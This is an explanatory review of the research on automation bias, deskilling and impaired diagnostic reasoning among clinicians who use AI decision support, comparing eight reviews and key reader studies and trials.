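# Automation bias, deskilling and impaired diagnostic reasoning in clinical AI: what the reviews conclude and why the evidence is hard to pool

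## What are automation bias, deskilling and impaired diagnostic reasoning?

Automation bias, deskilling and impaired diagnostic reasoning are three ways that working with artificial intelligence (AI) can harm a clinician's own judgement. The software involved is called a clinical decision support system (CDSS), which is any program that gives a clinician advice, alerts or risk estimates about a particular patient, whether it uses hand-written rules or patterns learned from data. These programs read scans, check prescriptions and propose diagnoses. In large trials they have helped clinicians find disease they would otherwise have missed, so the harms need to be weighed against that benefit.

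### One mammogram, three measurements

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. For example, a radiologist might see that an AI system has scored a screening mammogram as low risk, look the image over and agree, missing a small cancer near the edge. This may be automation bias, but it may also be an ordinary miss, since radiologists also overlook small cancers when they read without AI. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare performance with and without the AI on the cases it gets wrong. The reading without AI can come from the same radiologist on another day or from a comparable one. Much of the evidence comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images or cases, usually with no effect on real patients.

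Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the machine, as when the AI marks a harmless cyst and the radiologist calls a healthy woman back for a biopsy. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. The two are harder to separate when a system scores every image, because a low score on a cancer is both wrong advice and a missing warning. Two research teams could classify the same mistake differently. The distinction is clearer in prescribing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) counted an omission error when a medical student failed to notice a dangerous prescription, and a commission error when the student withheld a safe drug because of a false alert.

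*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) defines deskilling as the degradation of competencies a person already had, through reduced practice. Deskilling needs a different test, based on unaided performance, which is how well a clinician does with the AI switched off. The natural comparison is with the same clinician's unaided performance before the AI arrived. In colonoscopy, the usual measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. A fall in the ADR on unaided procedures after a hospital adopted AI would be a sign of deskilling, even if the ADR remained high with the AI running.

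A trainee may have no skill to lose yet. Natali and colleagues use the term "upskilling inhibition" for a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because the machine does the work that would have taught it. A before-and-after comparison is little use for detecting this, because trainees start low and mostly improve anyway. Researchers have to compare trainees who learned with the AI against trainees who learned without it, and test both groups unaided. In an editorial, *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) imagine a resident whose software immediately classifies a complex fracture and recommends how to fix it. They write that such a resident may become "highly proficient at verifying an answer without learning how to generate ...".

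Diagnostic reasoning is impaired when a clinician generates, weighs or revises possible explanations for a finding worse when using AI than when working without it. A radiologist who notices a shadow, for example, should consider several explanations (a cancer, a cyst, a scar from earlier surgery) and look for evidence that separates them, such as the images from the last screening round. Researchers mark the written reasoning against a scoring guide or check only the final diagnosis. Unlike measurements of automation bias, these can include cases where the AI was right. The two overlap when experimenters give clinicians wrong advice and then mark their reasoning. The final diagnosis is the cruder measure because a radiologist can get it right without any reasoning, by accepting a correct AI score without looking at the images.

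These harms can also occur separately. A radiologist may follow a wrong AI score but still read scans as well as ever when the AI is off. An endoscopist who has become worse at finding growths unaided may still get excellent results as long as the software keeps marking them.

### The origin in aviation

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, studied what happens when aircraft computers detect faults as well as fly the plane. They used the term for the errors people make when they take a machine's prompts as a shortcut, a "heuristic replacement" for staying alert and working through the information themselves. With colleagues, they had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which two kinds of these errors could occur. Lyell and colleagues later applied Mosier and Skitka's definition to prescribing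 almost word for word.

Pilots might miss things simply because monitoring is dull. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a laboratory test of that possibility. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated monitor that prompted them when something needed a response. The monitor gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The students with the monitor knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always right.

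Many of the same papers use a related term, complacency, usually for a failure to monitor a system that has mostly worked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the psychological research, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

### What the tools show, and what it costs to check them

Three sorts of tool recur in the medical studies, and they put very different things in front of the clinician.

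Rule-based alerts are the oldest kind of clinical decision support and among the most common. In Lyell and colleagues' simulated prescribing system, a warning appeared when the user entered a drug that broke a rule, first in general terms and then with the details. The user had to remove the drug or override the warning and give a reason. The alert linked to the drug's entry in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference work, so the user could check the alert by reading that entry and comparing it with the patient's history. Checking whether the system had missed a problem took more work, because the user had to look up every drug on the list.

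Image-detection systems mark spots on a scan or on live colonoscopy video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review by Sánchez (2026), points out that a clinician can easily check such a flag by inspecting the marked region. But where the software has marked nothing, the clinician can check it only by searching the whole image, as they would have done without the software. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. Some systems also propose a grade for the entire mammogram, which a radiologist can verify only by grading the mammogram themselves.

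A doctor can type a case history into a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and receive a list of possible diagnoses with written arguments for each. Sánchez argues that checking this answer takes much the same reasoning as reaching a conclusion alone. Vaishya and Vaish add that a fluent, coherent recommendation reduces the effort clinicians put into thinking of an alternative. Language models can also confabulate, or confidently state invented facts, which *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on language models in infectious disease, describes as easily overlooked. Fluent text plausibly makes automation bias more likely than a coloured box on a scan does, but Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly.

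The idea that automation bias depends on how hard the machine's output is to check fits much of what follows, but it is not established. Human factors specialists had mostly held that the bias arises when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also found it in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones in which the output was complicated to verify. But they found that few studies had tested the bias statistically against a control condition. When Lyell and colleagues varied the difficulty of their prescribing scenarios, from six pieces of information about the patient and prescriptions to seventeen, the students made no more automation-bias errors on the harder ones.

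### Why the model's accuracy is not the clinician's

Developers usually report how often a model is right on a set of test cases. A clinician who uses a model that is right 90% of the time may still be right less often than that. Skitka's flight experiment shows why, and also why an aid that helps overall can still cause some errors.

Besides the six events on which it gave no prompt, the monitor gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students obeyed it on 3.92 of these on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Even so, students with the monitor did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. From the reported averages, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the monitor was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If they had kept relying on it to the same degree, the advantage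 would have vanished once the monitor failed on about one event in five. A machine's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how well people will perform with it, because their performance also depends on what they do when it is wrong.

Sánchez describes a starker case of missed benefit in medicine. In a randomised trial, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and some also had access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. The median reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but most of that advantage did not carry over to the physicians who had access to it.

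Clinicians benefit more from AI's ability in bounded visual tasks. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported mammogram reading and 5.0 with standard reading. In a colonoscopy trial, computer-aided detection raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez's explanation is that visual output is easier to check. An endoscopist can look again at a marked spot, whereas a physician cannot readily tell when to accept a paragraph of diagnostic argument. The language-model trial did not test that explanation, and poor prompting or attachment to a first impression would explain its result about as well.

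A model can also be less accurate on the ward than it was in development. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did so, across 38,455 hospitalisations, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians who see alerts one patient at a time would struggle to notice how often the alerts are wrong, and without knowing that, they would find it hard to judge each one well.

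### Systematic, scoping and narrative reviews

Most readers meet this evidence through reviews, which differ in purpose and method. In a systematic review, the authors set the question, search terms and inclusion rules in advance, search several databases, and explain which studies they included and excluded. They usually also assess each study's risk of bias, which is the chance that its design or conduct distorted its result. A scoping review describes how much research exists on a topic and of what kind, often without grading it. In a narrative review, the author uses judgement to select sources and build an interpretation.

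Natali and colleagues combined a systematic and a narrative review in one paper. For the systematic review, they searched three databases, found 60 records, removed 31 duplicates and screened the rest against written criteria. This left 16 papers, and tracing citations added six more. For the narrative review, they searched Google Scholar, followed references from paper to paper and chose 62 articles for their conceptual relevance and range of perspectives. Another team could repeat and check the database search but could not reproduce the narrative selection exactly. A systematic search does not make the papers it finds any stronger, and these 22 include essays, opinion pieces and six interview studies of people's beliefs or expectations about AI.

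Sánchez acknowledges the limits of a narrative review. One person screened the records without keeping a log, so the paper cannot report how many were excluded. Where several sources supported a point, Sánchez kept the one with the strongest design and the most relevant outcome. This approach is reasonable for making an argument but poorly suited to estimating how often something happens.

Some systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, or pooling, which calculates a weighted average of the effects measured in each study. More precise studies usually count for more. Pooling ten trials of colonoscopy software that all report the ADR can produce a useful number. But an average of a fall in the ADR, a count of wrongly withheld drugs and a score for written reasoning would have no unit and no clinical meaning. Reviewers call such differences in people, tasks, tools, designs or measures heterogeneity.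 They also use the word for the spread of true effects, beyond chance, that results from these differences. When there is too much heterogeneity to pool the studies, reviewers can use narrative synthesis, which summarizes the findings in words and tables without a combined effect. Systematic reviews can use this method as well as narrative reviews. Sánchez used it for the evidence on harm because the studies looked at different mechanisms with different designs.

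## Which reviews exist, and what do they conclude?

Eight reviews published between 2012 and October 2026 cover most of the research on these harms. The early ones deal with automation bias and draw on aviation as much as on medicine. Reviews of deskilling came later. Sánchez's review, the most recent, comes closest to covering all three harms together. Only the oldest review contains a pooled estimate of harm.

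### Goddard's pooled estimate

In the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), Goddard reviewed studies of how often automation bias occurs, what causes it and what reduces it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a journal version the same year. Goddard searched five databases between September 2009 and January 2010, with no limit on publication date, and screened 13,821 papers, of which 74 were included. About 30 of these came from health care and nearly as many from aviation. Goddard included other fields because clinical researchers seldom looked for automation bias and, when they did report it, often treated it as a secondary finding.

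Most of the 74 studies found people did better overall with decision support. The findings on error were more mixed, especially for software that marks suspicious spots on scans. In four studies, inaccurate software lowered both sensitivity (the share of diseased cases readers catch) and specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly clear). In four others, readers using the software caught more disease but also raised more false alarms. Some researchers looked for automation bias and found none, but Goddard concluded that it "appears to be a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields".

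Goddard's meta-analysis pooled four health care studies with high quality scores and similar methods. Each compared how often clinicians made mistakes when a computer gave them incorrect information and when they worked on the same material without the computer. Three used electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity, with or without a mistaken computer interpretation. The fourth compared how often nurses noticed errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

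Clinicians who saw incorrect computer output made the wrong decision on 231 of 427 occasions (about 54%), compared with 172 of 407 (about 42%) for those without the output. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so incorrect output made a wrong decision about 26% more likely. These were hard cases, and clinicians often made the same mistake without the computer. From the raw counts, wrong decisions in the computer group exceeded the number expected without it by only about a fifth of the group's total. A study that only counts how often clinicians agree with wrong advice will therefore overstate how often the advice misled them.

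Goddard's four results varied no more than chance would produce (I² = 0%), but four studies are too few to reveal much heterogeneity. The three ECG studies carry 87% of the weight, so the estimate mostly reflects doctors reading ECGs between 1995 and 2009. The nursing study is only loosely comparable, because a typed order is not advice in the way a computer's reading of an ECG is. The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because one ECG study contributed 360 decisions from only thirty physicians, and the pooling method treats those decisions as separate observations.

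Goddard called the analysis "small" and "indicative", and had too few studies to check whether negative results had gone unpublished. The effect was in the same direction in all four studies, which makes that direction credible. But 1.26 can't be used to estimate the risk with a mammography system or a language model.

Goddard thought a clearer measure was the "negative consultation", in which a clinician has the right answer, sees the machine's advice and switches to a wrong one. This measure excludes clinicians who would have been wrong anyway. Researchers had mostly reported such switches in passing, without a control group, so Goddard could not include them in the meta-analysis.

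### From automation to machine learning

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed a narrower question, whether automation bias depends on doing several tasks at once. They searched nine databases for work from 1983 to 2015, identified 890 papers and included 40, only six of which came from health care. Goddard had found about 30 health care studies five years earlier, so the low number is probably due in part to stricter criteria. Lyell and Coiera accepted only studies of automation-assisted tasks in which errors had occurred and participants could both check the machine and do the task by hand.

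They rated how hard each task's output was to verify, and concluded that automation bias "appears to be associated with the degree of cognitive load", the mental effort a decision demands. They described the literature as fragmented, with large discrepancies in how researchers reported the bias.

Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*, asked whether doctors diagnose better with machine-learning software than without it. Their review would show harm if the software made doctors worse on average, though harm was not its main subject. They searched three databases and unpublished sources for work from January 2010 to May 2019, and included 37 studies from 8,112 titles. All 37 used medical images, and the median study had four clinicians.

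This review also assesses its evidence more carefully than the other seven. At least two people independently assessed every study with two standard risk-of-bias tools, one for claims about diagnostic accuracy and one for the comparison between doctors with and without the software. Vasey and colleagues rated 28 of the 37 studies at high risk of bias in at least one area on the accuracy tool, and six at serious or critical risk on the comparison tool.

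Vasey and colleagues counted the results rather than pooling them, because the conditions, outcomes and measures differed too much. Of 107 results with a significance test, 54 were increases, 49 showed no clear change and four were decreases. Two of the decreases were in reading time, where a decrease is welcome. In the six studies that came closest to ordinary clinical conditions, 16 of 20 results showed no difference. The reviewers concluded that there was "only sparse evidence" linking the software to better diagnosis.

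A count like this gives large and small improvements the same weight, and a study with four readers can easily miss a real effect. The 49 unclear results are therefore weak evidence that the software made no difference. The count is even less informative about automation bias, because none of the subgroup analyses separated out the cases where the software was wrong. The search also ended before the first results of the Swedish mammography trial came out, so "sparse evidence" is out of date for breast screening.

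### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 reviewers could concentrate on systems that learn from data. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, searched four databases, including Google Scholar, for experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025. They asked five questions:

- what causes automation bias
- whether it occurs together with other cognitive biases
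- whether explanations from the AI reduce it
- whether users need to understand AI to resist it
- whether people differ in how prone they are to it

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. The studies come from several fields, so not all of the participants were clinicians. Romeo and Conti also used "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably, which makes it harder to separate people who followed bad advice from people who stopped monitoring.

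Their main conclusion is about explainable AI, which is software that gives some reason for its output. They found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but "are often insufficient to improve decision accuracy or mitigate" automation bias. Overly technical explanations, and sometimes simplistic ones, could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. They recommended designs that make users check the output themselves.

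Natali and colleagues reviewed deskilling a few months later. The systematic part of their review covered 22 papers from PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science, in which they found 17 separate concerns. They sorted these by the skills that a British examination for trainee physicians tests, such as physical examination, differential diagnosis and clinical judgement, and twelve fitted. The other five were about organisations, such as a hospital that can no longer cope when its software fails, or about the use of AI itself, such as being unable to challenge its output.

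Of the 22 papers, eight raised the loss of clinical knowledge and interpretation as a concern, and eight raised poorer reasoning and judgement. These counts show how widely people worry about each harm, not how often it happens. None of the papers is an experiment that tested clinicians with the AI switched off. The search terms may be part of the reason, because the search could have missed a study that measured a fall in unaided performance but didn't use "deskilling" or a similar phrase.

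Some papers treated over-reliance on AI as the cause of deskilling, and others treated it as a result. Natali and colleagues wrote that "conclusive evidence remains limited" and that most accounts were speculative or scattered across disciplines. They called for studies that follow clinicians over time.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) examined what makes AI advice help or fail to help while the AI is in use, in a scoping review titled *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. They searched MEDLINE, Web of Science and Embase for papers published between June 2013 and May 2025, screened 5,850 and included 45. They did not rate risk of bias or pool the results.

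Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 decision-makers, because they wanted findings about people and not just about individual decisions. This rule excluded 222 studies at the full-text stage and affected the result more than the choice of databases did. None of the 37 studies in Vasey and colleagues' review would have met it.

The 45 remaining studies are larger but not much closer to real practice. Only two took place in working clinical settings, 12 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled, three used a language model, and one followed clinicians' behaviour over time. Thirty-three measured performance, but only five of those also measured attitudes and actions, so it is often unclear why performance rose or fell.

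Jackson and colleagues regarded two findings as their most robust. Clinicians' attitudes to AI predicted whether they would accept its recommendations, and wrong recommendations lowered their performance "substantially". Of 13 studies that measured the effect of explainable AI on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise against trying to raise trust in general and recommend "appropriate trust", which means that clinicians accept the AI's advice only when it deserves acceptance.

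The strongest wording about deskilling comes from a review of the risk among physicians by Heudel, Crochet, Filori and colleagues in *AI in medicine* (2026). They call it a scoping review in the title but a narrative review in the methods. They searched PubMed, Embase and literature outside the journals, up to August 2025. They concluded that empirical studies, "although limited in number", "consistently demonstrate that AI can inadvertently impair physicians' performance" or reduce their opportunities to maintain their skills.

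That sentence covers more than deskilling, and so does the evidence behind it. *AI in medicine* presents four main examples:

- a fall in unaided adenoma detection in Polish colonoscopy centres
- radiologists misled by wrong prompts on mammograms
- participants in a pathology experiment who dropped correct diagnoses after seeing wrong AI suggestions
- a fall of 80–85% in case volumes at British cytology laboratories, where staff examine cells under a microscope

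Only in the colonoscopy example did researchers measure what clinicians could do without AI after working with it. The mammogram and pathology examples show automation bias. The cytology laboratories lost their cases because the country changed its first-line cervical screening test, which had nothing to do with AI. Their loss still shows how a change in workflow can deprive trainees of practice they need.

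### How Sánchez grades the claims

Sánchez (October 2026) had more recent evidence and was more cautious about it. Sánchez searched Scopus, PubMed/MEDLINE and two Latin American databases, in English, Spanish and Portuguese, for studies from 2015 onward. The main findings rest on nine primary studies, which Sánchez appraised with an adapted checklist for trials, cohort studies and diagnostic studies. Sánchez did not formally assess the risk of bias across everything the search retrieved.

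The review's most useful part is its scheme for grading claims. Sánchez calls a claim "demonstrated" if at least one randomised or prospective study supports it, with an appropriate comparison group and an outcome measured on patients or the task. A "signal" rests on a single study or a design that leaves other explanations open, such as a before-and-after comparison or a simulated reading session. A "hypothesis" is plausible but untested. Sánchez labels his or her own recommendations separately so readers don't mistake them for findings.

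Under this scheme, the claims that AI support increases cancer detection in mammography screening and adenoma detection in colonoscopy count as demonstrated. Four claims about harm to clinicians' performance count as signals: wrong AI suggestions lower radiologists' accuracy, readers miss more cancers when the AI misses them, wrong advice from a language model misleads even physicians with training in AI, and unaided adenoma detection falls after routine AI use.

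The label "demonstrated" can rest on a single trial. Sánchez applies it to the null result of the GPT-4 trial, which used only six written cases. That trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

The label "signal" may also understate the evidence from one of the studies of harm. In the trial of physicians with AI training, researchers randomly assigned 44 of them to receive either ordinary suggestions from a language model or suggestions with errors planted in half the cases. Sánchez graded the result as a signal because the trial had no untrained group, which is a good reason to doubt any claim about the value of training. But random assignment supports the simpler claim that wrong suggestions led to worse reasoning than ordinary ones. The trial cannot show whether the physicians who received the errors did worse than they would have done without AI.

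Sánchez also warns against treating weak evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom a harm, so the imbalance in the evidence may partly reflect what they set out to find.

| Review | Subject | Search | Studies included | Appraisal and synthesis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard (2012) | Rate, causes and prevention of automation bias | Five databases, no start date, to January 2010 | 74, about 30 from health care | Quality scores; pooled four studies | Automation bias "fairly robust" across fields; risk ratio 1.26 |
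| Lyell and Coiera (2017) | Multitasking, task complexity and automation bias | Nine databases, 1983–2015 | 40, six from health care | Rated how hard each task was to verify; no pooled estimate | Bias "appears" to go with cognitive load |
| Vasey and colleagues (2021) | Diagnosis with and without machine-learning software | Three databases and unpublished sources, 2010–2019 | 37, all imaging | Two risk-of-bias tools; counted results | "Only sparse evidence" of better diagnosis |
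| Romeo and Conti (2025) | Automation bias with AI, in several fields | Four databases, 2015–2025 | 35 experiments | Narrative synthesis around five questions | Explanations "often insufficient" to reduce bias |
| Natali and colleagues (2025) | Deskilling and upskilling inhibition | Three databases, plus Google Scholar for the narrative part | 22 systematic, 62 narrative | Sorted concerns by clinical skill | Risk of skill loss; conclusive evidence "limited" |
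| Jackson and colleagues (2026) | What makes AI advice help or fail | Three databases, 2013–2025 | 45, each with at least 30 decision-makers | No risk-of-bias rating; counted results | Wrong advice lowers performance "substantially" |
| Heudel and colleagues (2026) | Deskilling among physicians | PubMed, Embase and other literature, to August 2025 | Trials, other empirical studies and theoretical papers | Narrative synthesis | Studies "consistently demonstrate" that AI can impair performance |
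| Sánchez (2026) | Effects of AI on diagnostic performance, and risks of reliance | Four databases, 2015 to August 2026 | Nine main primary studies | Adapted checklist; graded claims; no pooling | Benefit in detection demonstrated; harms mostly signals |

### Agreement on wrong advice, disagreement on experience and lost skill

The reviewers who looked at wrong AI advice agree that it misleads clinicians, including senior ones. Some of this agreement adds little evidence, because Heudel and colleagues and Sánchez both rely on the same mammography study of 27 radiologists. In that study, even the most experienced readers did worse after wrong suggestions.

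But the reviews agree even without that study. It had too few participants for Jackson and colleagues to include, and they reached a similar conclusion from other work. In nine of the ten studies they counted, clinicians performed worse with wrong advice. Goddard's four studies are older than any in Jackson and colleagues' search, so the finding holds across different decades and tools, although nearly all the evidence comes from tests and simulations.

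It is less clear whether experience offers some protection. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts. Of the studies that measured agreement with AI in general, five found that experts agreed with it less and five found no clear relationship. Researchers also defined expertise differently, some by years of practice and others by level of training.

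Part of the confusion comes from mixing up resistance to bad advice with benefit from good advice. Vasey and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians more often improved with the software, but the same clinicians could also be easier to mislead. Suppose a system is right on 90 cases out of 100, and a junior doctor who would get 70 right alone always follows it. If the doctor is equally likely to err whether the system is right or wrong, following it corrects about 27 mistakes and causes about seven, for a net gain of 20. A specialist who would get 92 right alone but also always follows the system drops to 90.

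Jackson and colleagues similarly explain the mixed results by noting that experts accept AI advice less readily, so they miss some of its benefit but also avoid some of its errors. They consider this caution appropriate for experts as a group, who have the least to gain from the advice. Individual clinicians still often fail to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

The reviews differ most on deskilling. Heudel and colleagues write as though studies had demonstrated it or something close to it, while Natali and colleagues describe it as a serious risk with little conclusive evidence behind it. Both attribute it to lost practice, and *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper on precision medicine, groups their accounts together. But agreement on why deskilling might happen is not evidence that it does, and the search for Sánchez's review found only one direct study of unaided performance after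 exposure to AI.

In the Polish colonoscopy study, adenoma detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centres began using AI. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the patients or the season could also have contributed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a 2026 prospective trial with 13 endoscopists, found no significant change in their unaided detection of polyps after they had used AI. For now, the evidence is better described as a "signal" of deskilling, as Sánchez puts it, than as a demonstration of it.

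## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Published estimates of how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice range from about 7% to more than half. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count as following the advice and which decisions they include in the denominator. Most experiments find that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate at tasks with a limited set of answers, such as grading a mammogram or judging whether a wound has a complication.

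### Planting wrong advice

A good clinical AI system may make too few errors to study efficiently, so researchers usually introduce errors deliberately. They gather cases with known answers, attach correct advice to some and wrong advice to others, and measure clinicians' accuracy on each kind.

Comparing accuracy on wrongly advised and correctly advised cases combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. Suppose a radiologist gets 60% of cases right alone, 80% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. The difference between the two kinds of advice is 50 percentage points, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 30 points, and correct advice raised it by the other 20. Researchers can separate the two effects by also measuring accuracy on the same cases without advice. If clinicians answer once before seeing the advice and once after, researchers can also count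 how often individual answers change.

### Mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

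| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms where the AI's suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists averaged two or three correct ratings and the very experienced ones five or six. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

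These figures include no comparison with unaided reading, so they cannot show how many of the wrong ratings the AI suggestions caused. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to grade anyway. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same follow-up.

A pilot study from the same year, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found a similar gap and also reported radiologists' accuracy without AI. They were right on 78% of decisions when the AI's suggestion was correct, 28% when it was wrong and 61% when they did not consult the AI. If the 61% applies equally to the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong, correct advice raised accuracy by 17 points and wrong advice lowered it by 33. Because the AI was right 73% of the time, radiologists who consulted it were right on 65% of decisions overall,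 slightly more than without it. On these figures, the advantage would disappear if the AI were wrong about a third of the time.

Other experiments with an unaided baseline have mostly found smaller losses:

- In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians choosing antidepressants scored 0.357 for accuracy without advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Correct advice raised the score to 0.384, an improvement that could easily be due to chance.
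- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy dropped by 4.8 points after wrong feedback. Among students it dropped by 9.6 points.
- In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot with general practitioners, correct diagnoses of skin lesions dropped by 24 points after wrong advice. The doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points at the same time.

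The measured loss therefore runs from about five points to about 33, across tasks that differ too much for an average to mean anything.

### Overturned judgements in pathology

A stricter method is to count only Goddard's negative consultations, in which wrong advice overturns a correct answer. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model that was highly accurate on only about half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because one kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable.

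The participants made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of them, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold that matters for the DNA test, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a correct answer 38 times. The researchers divided 38 by 560 and reported an automation bias rate of about 7%. The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. When participants were not under time pressure, their mean error was 11.7 percentage points with AI and 13.6 without it.

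The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, so it understates how often pathologists gave up a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong. Many of the estimates involved a correct AI prediction or a first answer that was already wrong, which made a negative consultation impossible. If, for example, 140 estimates had combined a correct first answer with wrong advice, the rate among those would have been 27%.

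Some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened without any AI. Estimates of the percentage of tumour cells vary a good deal, and someone who says 28% one week may well say 23% two weeks later. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so the number of reversals due to this ordinary variation is unknown.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Participants abandoned a correct answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4). The researchers concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the errors varied so widely within each set of 19 that the difference could easily be due to chance.

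Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the same 560 estimates to see how far people moved towards the AI's number. They treated each final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to the AI. It was about 0.44, so someone who first said 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 10% would typically finish near 21%, crossing the 25% line without accepting the AI's figure. The weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

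Participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.74 when it was closer. More experienced participants moved their estimates less towards the AI's. These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because a careful second estimate and the AI's estimate both tend towards the true percentage, so they would agree to some extent even if the participant ignored the AI.

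### Any agreement, or only a reversal?

Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), used a broader definition, counting any agreement with wrong advice. The 210 nurses and physicians in the study judged from photographs whether the skin at the edge of chronic wounds was macerated, or softened by moisture. They judged six images without help and then six with AI recommendations, three of which were wrong. Nobody had told them that the recommendations could be wrong. On average they agreed with about 39% of the wrong ones, counting "not sure" as half an agreement.

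As in Goddard's ECG studies, some participants would have made the same mistake without the AI. A yes-or-no task has only one wrong answer, so any unaided mistake matches the wrong advice. In another study of the same task, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, clinicians working without AI were right 79.3% of the time. If the images in the two studies were about equally hard, roughly 21 of the 39 percentage points reflect mistakes participants would have made anyway.

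Clinicians can reach the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without seeing its advice. Researchers can measure how often this happens by generating the advice and hiding it from some of the clinicians. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised study, physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when they could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden. The difference of 16.5 points is a better guide to the AI's influence than the 56.9%, although with so few consultations it could be due to chance.

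Counting only reversals avoids most of this problem, but clinicians don't always reverse a correct answer because they followed the AI. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 reader study, covers 1,300 assessments of ear images. After seeing the AI's output, clinicians corrected 384 mistakes and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the first answer had matched the AI's, so the clinician had moved away from correct advice. At most 13 of the 46 changes came from following wrong advice. Distrusting the AI was usually the bigger mistake in this study. When clinicians rejected a recommendation that differed from their own answer, their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of 104 cases.

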